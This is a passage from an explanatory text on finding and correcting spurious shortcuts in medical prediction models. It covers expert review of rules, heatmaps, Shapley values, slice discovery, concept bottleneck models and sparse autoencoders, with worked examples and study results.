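In one case, patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale died less often than the clinicians expected. Patients with breathing tubes were recorded with the lowest possible score because staff could not assess their responses, so the low scores included both these patients and deeply unresponsive ones. Among patients with scores below 8, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without.

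The other fault concerned a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. A high value is a good sign, but some rules linked high values to more deaths than the clinicians expected. The measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Nearly all the patients with missing values had no breathing tube. A rule with a threshold just above 332.6 therefore separated patients with real measurements, most of whom had a tube, from patients with filled-in values. Among patients with values above about 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

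Random forests had ranked this oxygen measure as the most important feature, and the clinicians had in effect done the same. The clinicians saw it as a sign of how well the lungs were working, but in the model it served as a proxy for having a breathing tube. Such a model could fail at a hospital that measured oxygen in more patients or filled in missing values differently. Once the builders know about the problem, they can record breathing tubes as a separate feature.

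These discoveries may be more useful than the penalty, because they let the builders correct the cause. The experts don't have to be right about every rule. When there is a large gap, the builders can check the records to see whether the data or the experts were wrong. Digitale and colleagues found no major data problem in their study.

### How much does the expert input help?

Digitale and colleagues trained their models on patients from one children's intensive-care unit, then tested them on later patients from the same unit and on patients from another hospital in the same health system.

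| Model | AUROC, same unit | AUROC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No expert input | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Disputed rules penalised | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Every version with expert input did slightly worse in the original unit but slightly better in the other hospital. The largest gain there was 0.007 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), which means the model correctly ordered about seven more pairs of cases per thousand. Digitale and colleagues think this gain is unlikely to matter clinically, and suggest that the two hospitals' patients were too similar for a larger effect.

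Even this small gain may be slightly overstated. The researchers had no separate data for choosing how many rules to drop, so 0.799 is the best of seven results on the test data. They also refitted the weights with a different kind of penalty when they added the expert ratings. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the clinicians without a version refitted the same way but without their ratings.

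In the original study, Gennatas and colleagues tested a larger change. They trained models on records from 2001 to 2008, then tested them on a rebuilt version of the same patients' records, in which many values had changed, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. Dropping the most disputed rules reduced accuracy on the original records but improved it on the rebuilt records and the new patients. Accuracy fell when they dropped all but the 53 least disputed rules. Models without the disputed rules stopped improving at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules.

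A newer system gives experts a larger role. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned a random forest into rules that warn of dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen. The team, which included employees of the monitor manufacturer Mindray, trained the forest on second-by-second recordings from 1,702 patients in Guangzhou. Statistical pruning left 389 rules, and 180 remained after three clinicians scored each one's plausibility. A panel of 15 then examined the cases that had triggered each rule and changed its conditions where they saw fit.

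On patients from Boston, the expert rules had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the forest at its best alarm threshold. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events that the system catches. The forest caught slightly more of the 2,529 events (1,109, compared with 1,045 for the rules) and typically gave 40 minutes' warning instead of 20, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct. The comparison can't isolate the clinicians' contribution, because the researchers also pruned the rules and readjusted their thresholds.

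### When the experts are wrong

Penalizing every rule that the experts dispute weakens true patterns along with false ones, because the experts are sometimes wrong. In the Boston study, the clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 when a patient's other measurements are good. They also underestimated the danger of high levels of urea and bilirubin, which earlier research had already linked to death.

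Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of ratings on which the experts differ, but it does not protect against an error they share. If they all make the same mistake, their ratings are close together, so the standard deviation is small and the penalty on the correct rule grows.

Rule 45 shows how hard it can be to tell whether the clinicians or the model was wrong. The rule covered every child still on the ventilator after 12 hours, and most of them were not ready to come off. Digitale and colleagues think the clinicians may have misread "12 hours on the ventilator" as describing children who were ready at that point, who probably have healthy lungs and a good chance of success. But the rule was also unstable. The frequency of success in the group it covered was 0 in the training set, 0.2 in later patients from the same unit and 0.4 at the other hospital. Dropping the rule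 was therefore reasonable, even if the clinicians had disputed it for the wrong reason.

The experts' ratings and the records also measured slightly different things. The clinicians rated a child's chance of coming off the ventilator successfully. The records counted a case as a success only if a doctor had removed the tube, so children who could have breathed alone but were still waiting counted as failures. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when doctors choose to remove the tube. As with asthma, the outcome partly reflects a treatment decision, and changing the weights of the rules can't remove that influence.

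In their first round of review, Wang and colleagues removed a rule only if the clinicians found it implausible and its accuracy was in the lowest third. This limited the damage from expert error, because a true discovery that surprised the clinicians could stay if it predicted well. But the same criterion would also keep the asthma rule, which was implausible and accurate.

Outcomes from another hospital can help builders decide how far to trust the experts. Gennatas and colleagues explain that builders who tune λ on patients from the training hospital will end up setting it to zero, because expert input only lowers accuracy there. The builders need patients from another hospital to choose λ, and a third set of patients to test the result. But if every hospital in the data treats asthma the same way, even those outcomes will favour keeping the asthma rule.

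## What do explanations of an opaque model reveal and miss?

Experts could find the asthma pattern because the pneumonia model had a graph for asthma. A neural network that reads X-rays may have seven million weights, and no single weight has a medical meaning. People inspect such a model with *post-hoc explanations*, which software computes from the trained model. These explanations have exposed serious faults, but they work best when someone already suspects the fault or happens to examine the right images.

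### Heatmaps, Shapley values and dependence plots

A *heatmap* colours the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's output f changes when pixel i becomes very slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The gradient can miss an important input if the model's response to it has levelled off. The cooperative's improved crop model, yield = 2 + 0.03 × min(x, 120), shows this with a single input. At 300 kg, an extra kilogram of fertiliser changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although fertiliser accounts for 3.6 of the 5.6 tonnes in the forecast. A method called *integrated gradients* averages the slope on the way from a baseline to the actual input:

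importance = (x − baseline) × average slope

From 0 to 300 kg, the average slope is 0.03 × 120/300 = 0.012, and 300 × 0.012 gives the missing 3.6 tonnes. But the answer depends on the baseline, and starting from 120 kg would give an importance of zero. A common baseline for images is an all-black picture, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if its blackness matters.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in the set S have the patient's own values and the rest take values from other patients. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

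φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set, and the fraction averages these changes over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from two features, age and temperature, and gives an 86-year-old with a high fever a 34% risk. The average risk is 10%. Given only the patient's age, the model predicts 16%, and given only the fever, it predicts 20%.

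age: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 20) = 10 points

fever: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 16) = 14 points

They add up to the 24-point difference between this patient and the average. The 46 features of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets, so software such as SHAP usually estimates the values instead of computing every term.

A *partial dependence plot* looks much like a graph from an additive model. To draw one for systolic blood pressure, software sets every patient's systolic pressure to 90, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for other pressures. An additive model's graph is part of its decision rule, but this curve shows average predictions for invented cases, some of which may combine features in impossible ways.

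Systolic pressure, for example, is always higher than diastolic pressure. Take two patients with readings of 90/60 and 160/100, and suppose the model makes these predictions:

| | Diastolic 60 | Diastolic 100 | Average shown in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic 90 | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Systolic 160 | 12% | 10% | 11% |

Between the two real patients, the predicted risk doubles from 5% to 10%. But the plot falls from 25% to 11%, because it includes a prediction for 90/100, which nobody can have. The model had no data there, so its 45% prediction is arbitrary. An *accumulated local effects* plot reduces the problem by changing each patient's value only slightly and adding up the resulting changes in the prediction. Many Shapley calculations have the same problem, since they also combine one patient's values with another's.

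Some unfamiliar queries are worth making. An agronomist would want to see what the original crop model predicts at 300 kg, because a farmer could spread that much. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which combinations could occur.

Explanations can also become less reliable on unfamiliar data, where experts most need them. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) warn that common methods are highly sensitive to shifts in the data. They instead train a second network to estimate the model's error, then measure how much that estimate rises when they mask each feature.

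### A fault that a heatmap found

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe a heatmap that exposed an unsuspected fault. They compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs, and both recognised horses well. The researchers explained the predictions with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from the output and divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit scores 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

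The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's prediction, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from car to horse. The ordinary test had not exposed the fault because its horse photographs had the tags too, but the heatmap revealed it without any external data.

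Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, and people miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program, SpRAy, that shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. For the older classifier, it separated photographs where the model relied on the horse and rider from those where it relied on a tag or on hurdles. It also revealed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this.

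### Faults that external data found first

In the best-known X-ray cases, testing on external data revealed the problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

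The network's AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the pooled data because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital helped it rank patients. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

To test this account, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

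| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The heatmaps in this study explained a separate network, which the researchers had trained to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training hospitals. The heatmaps highlighted the most visible clue, the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the picture to show left and right. Other parts of the image also contained clues. When the researchers divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

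People found another clue by looking at the images themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the inpatient wards, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks that followed the design of several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heatmaps suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

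The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing the images. Swapping the markers in one pair of X-rays lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative patient. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of those swaps had as large an effect. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes this strategy as counterfactual testing, which changes one factor, holds the rest constant and checks the prediction.

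Testing on external data can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and familiar hospitals. A COVID-19 model that relied on either could therefore pass an external test without detecting the disease.

Another method searches the data for shortcuts before anyone explains a disease model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness, and tests whether that property alone separates positive from negative images. Such a property separated them in a COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

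### Looking for a fault without knowing what it is

Someone inspecting a model before deployment may have no external test data and no particular spurious correlation in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They introduced the spurious correlations themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show.

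In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers altered the training images of children before puberty by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background. They counted a model as faulty if making the same change to other images switched its prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every type of change. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

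They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Heatmap method | Faulty model, tag | Faulty model, blur | Sound model, tagged image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
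| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation (keeps only positive signals) | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps showed the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but they didn't show the blur. The last column gives the false alarms, where heatmaps highlighted the tag even though the model ignored it. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on it. When the researchers used images without the planted signal, they found no reliable sign of the fault.

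Two other kinds of explanation gave similar results. One measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and the other ranks the training images that most influenced the prediction. Both could reveal the tag, but only to someone who thought to test for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

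| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heatmaps and concept scores made unwarned participants slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but not cautious enough to reject it. Only participants given both a warning and concept scores rated it below the midpoint. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and none was judging X-rays as a radiologist would, so the study provides little evidence about experts in their own field.

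The horse tag was easier to detect than these planted faults. It was visible and compact, it appeared in the images the researchers inspected, and they had a second model whose heatmap looked quite different.

In their reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each signal planted in simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these networks, then tested whether it could tell which of the other 60 relied on the signal, where guessing would be right half the time.

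The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from a single heatmap, depending on the signal, and 80% to 89% of the time from influential training images. It could often detect the fault even from heatmaps of images that lacked the planted signal. But for each signal, it had trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same fault. A hospital whose model has an unknown fault has no such collection, so the result supports developing automatic detectors more than it supports trusting people to notice faults.

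A heatmap can also fail to show why a model made an error when the cause lies in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training photographs. When it misclassified a sheep without a patch, a standard heatmap of that photograph could not reveal the cause, because the patch wasn't in it. The paper's method traces a prediction back to regions of the training images.

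Other shortcuts aren't confined to one part of an image. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 properties of patients, scanners and procedures in a set of breast MRI scans. One of the two dominant spurious signals was the scanner's magnetic field strength, which affects the whole image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images that gave human experts no visible clue. A radiologist would not be able to recognise such a signal even with a perfect heatmap.

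Shortcuts can also vary from image to image. Averaging heatmaps across a dataset can reveal a tag that is always in the same corner, but may hide a marker whose position changes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) therefore maps how the shortcut regions a model relies on vary between images and tests whether altering those regions changes the trained model's performance.

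### Grouping the errors

*Slice discovery* starts from a model's errors and looks for *slices*, sets of cases that have something in common, where the model often fails. One example is X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, and some models learned to detect the drain, so they often missed the condition in patients who had not yet received one. If the records listed drains, anyone could compare the error rates with and without them. Slice discovery looks for such groups when the records don't identify them.

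Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* introduces a method called Domino, which has three steps:

1. A network trained on both pictures and text turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content have similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm finds groups of similar images on which the model makes many errors of the same kind.
3. Software describes each group with the text whose numbers are closest to it.

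The lab tested Domino on 1,235 slices on which it had deliberately made models perform badly. Domino found 36% of them.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people can tell what the images in a group have in common. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a network had often missed an object, such as a train or broccoli. The students described the kind of photograph they thought caused the errors. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

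| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. Three students described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for just 25% of the groups that the two algorithms found. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the rate for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups.

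Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms tend to select errors. If a network recognises most trains in snow, an algorithm could still collect the few snowy photographs that the network got wrong, and anyone looking at them would conclude that snow caused the errors. Checking that conclusion requires testing the network on other snowy photographs.

Radiologists have the same trouble explaining a model's errors on X-rays as students have explaining a network's errors on broccoli, even though radiologists know more about their subject. An algorithm can group the errors, but Stanford AI Lab notes that the groups often don't match any concept a domain expert would understand. The images in a group may share a scanner setting that nobody can see, or the algorithm may have combined errors with unrelated causes.

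Written reports can supply some of the missing words. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to use radiology reports and scanner records. The software finds words that are more common among misclassified images than correctly classified ones of the same class. When the researchers planted a fault involving medical devices, it returned words such as "tube" and "line". The planted property appeared in 64% of the ten most typical images in the group found using images and scanner records, compared with 57% using images alone and 47% of all errors.

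When the fault was mislabelled frontal X-rays, the software returned the word "portable". Someone who knows radiology would recognise that this indicates a frontal view, but to others the word seems unrelated. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to write fuller descriptions, partly because manual inspection requires expertise and is prone to confirmation bias.

Slice discovery also works only if the model makes errors that can be grouped. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. If every collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, a model that relied on drains would make few errors, and no algorithm could find the slice.

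### Penalising reliance on irrelevant inputs

Once experts know which part of an input is irrelevant, they can mark it, and the builders can train a model to rely on it less. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by penalising gradients. Let Aₙᵢ be 1 if an expert has marked input i as irrelevant in training case n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises a loss of the form

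prediction error + λ Σ Aₙᵢ (∂f/∂xₙᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all cases and inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if small changes to the marked inputs don't affect the output. In experiments on several datasets, Ross and colleagues found that their models generalised much better when conditions differed between training and test. They also describe a version that needs no marks and produces several models with different decision rules, from which an expert could choose.

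In the earlier infection example, the linear model predicts severity from exposure and body temperature, and a is how strongly infection raises temperature. The gradient for temperature is its weight w, so marking temperature as irrelevant adds a penalty of λw² to the mean squared error. Training at a = 1 gives w = 1/(2 + λ) and a weight of 1 − w on exposure, so increasing λ shifts weight from temperature to exposure.

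| λ | Weight on temperature | Error at a = 1 | Error at a = 0.5 | Error at a = 0 | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.844 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.915 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Temperature removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A moderate penalty limits the damage when the relationship reverses, while keeping some of the information from temperature. At a = 0.5, λ = 2 does better than either using temperature without a penalty or removing temperature. To choose λ, the builders need data on patients from another hospital, as they do for the penalty on disputed rules.

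The penalty has further limits with images. A gradient measures the effect of only very small changes, so it can be zero in a marked region even though removing the tag there would change the prediction, as with fertiliser at 300 kg. Experts also can't mark off a blur or a magnetic field that affects the whole image, and marking off a chest drain may also mark off part of the lung that the model has to examine.

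A network can also replace one clue with another. In the pneumonia study, penalising the network for using the corner markers would have left many other regions that identify the hospital. If both hospitals have the same rate of pneumonia in the training data, as Zech and colleagues arranged in their experiment, recognising the hospital from any of these clues no longer helps the network predict pneumonia. Builders can balance the rates without knowing which pixels matter, but they have to know that the hospital is the problem.

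## Do a model's internal representations match the field's concepts?

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Each sign is a *concept*, a property that experts in the field name and use. A neural network that grades X-rays receives only pixels, but it may represent bone spurs in its *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as they process an image. If experts could find their concepts in the activations, they could examine the network's grading in terms of bone spurs instead of pixels.

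People who say that a model "has learned" a concept may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the concept | Train a small model to read it from them | The network may not use what the small model reads |
| The network uses the concept | Change the activations and see whether the prediction changes | The change may alter other concepts too |
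| The network uses it as the field does | Compare its effect with expert knowledge in varied cases | The experts may be wrong |

### From reading a concept to testing its use

A *linear probe* is the small model in the first test. Researchers run labelled images through the finished network, record the activations h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

ĉ = w · h + b

comes close to the experts' label for the concept. If the probe works on held-out images, a weighted sum of the activations contains the concept.

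In a hypothetical network, the last layer has one activation, h₁, that rises as the joint narrows and another, h₂, that rises with bone spurs. The network's arthritis score is f = 3h₁. A probe with weights (0, 1) tracks bone spurs perfectly, but the score doesn't depend on h₂.

*Concept activation vectors* go a step further. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the method, which has four steps:

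1. Someone collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. In one case, 30 photographs per concept were enough.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations. The vector v, of length one, points at right angles to the boundary, towards the concept.
3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, software calculates how fast the class score f rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative, ∇f · v, where ∇f lists how fast f rises with each activation.
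4. The final score is the share of the zebra images for which this number is positive.

Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The score depends only on whether a concept's effects are positive or negative, not on their size, so a concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect can still score 1.

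In the invented network, ∇f is (3, 0). With v = (0, 1) for bone spurs, the derivative is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct. But worn knees often have both spurs and a narrow joint, so a radiologist's examples of spurs tend to have a high h₁ too. The classifier may then learn v = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a derivative of 1.8 and wrongly suggests that the network uses spurs. Examples with spurs and a normal joint would correct the error, but they have to be collected by someone who can recognise both.

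An *intervention* sets an activation a to a new value a′ and lets the rest of the network run. If m is some measure of the output, then

effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with grammar in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Researchers give a language model the text "The teacher" and replace one activation with the value it takes for "The teachers". If the model then predicts "are" as more likely than "is", that activation helps determine the verb form. This method can test a change as large as the difference between two real inputs, whereas a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes.

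Intervening on a concept is harder when it is spread over many activations. Moving the invented network's activations along v = (0.6, 0.8) would change how it represents joint space as well as spurs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept alone.

A model can also pass both tests but use a concept differently than the field does. For example, the oxygen measure in the Boston intensive-care data served as a proxy for whether a patient had a breathing tube.

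### Comparing networks with what doctors look for

Kim and colleagues first checked their concept scores against a direct measure of what networks had relied on. They printed captions on training photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each one had relied on the picture. The concept scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who saw heatmaps for the same task identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

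Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, however, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that usually indicates grade 2. This may explain why it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. They didn't test such a correction, and they consulted only one doctor about one model.

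This method needs a set of examples for every concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares a network's units with a whole list of concepts. Like Domino, the tool that groups a model's errors, it uses a second network trained on pictures and text, in this case about skin lesions. The second network gives each unit a position that software can compare with written descriptions.

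The researchers based their list on the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The list therefore included a ragged border and a blue-white veil. It also covered harmless lesions, other diseases, and distractions such as rulers, hairs and band-aids.

The network had units for irregular streaks and a blue-white veil, which are valid signs of melanoma. It also had units for a measuring scale, a blue band-aid and red skin, which were highly relevant to its predictions. It used the scale somewhat more for melanoma, and relied strongly on the band-aid and red skin for "other" diagnoses. Finding the field's concepts in a network therefore doesn't show that it relies only on them.

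The list of distractions came from earlier studies, so the search could miss any that those studies hadn't described. Some entries also need a specialist's judgement. Band-aids are irrelevant to any diagnosis, but redness can be a sign of some skin diseases.

### Making the model predict the concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* doesn't leave the concepts to chance. Its first part, g, turns an X-ray x into scores for concepts that experts have chosen and labelled. Its second part, f, sees only those scores:

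prediction = f(g(x))

A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct the model's bone spur score, and the model then recalculates the grade. Because the correction changes a number in the model, a concept such as swelling could be useful even if it is only a symptom of the disease and not a cause.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

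- *Independent* training fits g to predict the experts' labels and fits f to predict the grade from those same labels.
- *Sequential* training finishes g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- *Joint* training fits both at once, minimising the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts.

They tested these on 36,369 cases from a study of knee arthritis. The model had to predict a grade from 0 to 3 by first predicting ten concepts, including bone spurs, joint narrowing and calcification. They also trained models to identify 200 bird species by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour. In a second version of the bird task, they pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing.

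| Model | Knee grade, typical error | Birds, share wrong | Birds with new backgrounds, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. The task suited the bottleneck because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. Bird attributes describe a species less completely, and the bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on ordinary bird photographs.

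With new backgrounds, the order reversed, and the bottleneck models made fewer errors. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background did little to predict it. The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half of the birds. Koh and colleagues warn that this protection depends on which concepts are used and how the data change, and they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to provide it.

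Linear probes trained on the standard knee network recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did, with a typical error of 0.68 compared with about 0.53. If experts already know which concepts matter, training a model with those concepts works better than looking for them afterwards.

Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values also cut the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Software made these replacements by copying in readings that radiologists had already recorded. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the result as an improvement after domain experts edited the predictions. Nobody tested whether a clinician at work would notice which concept was wrong, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit from real collaboration would take careful studies with people.

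### What concept scores can hide

A bottleneck blocks shortcuts only if each score contains information only about its concept. Any other information that passes through the scores is called *concept leakage*.

Suppose a jointly trained model has one concept, bone spurs, and its X-rays come from two hospitals. It scores patients with spurs 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.97 at the second, where arthritis is usually worse. Anyone reading either score would conclude that a spur is present, and the concept is 100% accurate. But f can learn that scores above 0.95 indicate the second hospital and predict a worse grade for them. The bone spur score then carries information about the hospital through the bottleneck.

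Correcting a concept can then make the prediction worse. If a radiologist confirms a spur at the first hospital by changing 0.90 to 1, f treats the patient as if they came from the second hospital. Koh and colleagues saw a failure that fits this pattern when they set λ to 0.01, which gave the grade far more weight in training than the concepts. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

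Independent training gives f less opportunity to learn such a code, because f's only inputs during training are the experts' labels. The independent model misclassified 24.0% of ordinary bird photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. On new backgrounds, both misclassified 48.2%. Leakage of background information would produce this pattern, but another possible explanation is that a score such as 0.6 reflects uncertainty about a blurred wing, which can help f classify the bird.

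When the list of concepts is incomplete, model builders may also let the final predictor, f, use the image directly. This can restore lost accuracy, but a clinician's correction to a concept no longer overrides everything the model infers about that concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and bottlenecks both start from a list of concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations and produces a list of its own, which people then try to name. Individual units rarely make a good list, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The procedure has five steps:

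1. Run many texts or images through the finished model and record the activations x at one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero for any one input.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b. Each direction vᵢ is an *internal feature*, and fᵢ is how active it is.
4. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|, so the autoencoder has to rebuild x accurately while keeping the total activity low.
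5. People, or a language model, examine the inputs that activate each feature most and describe what they have in common.

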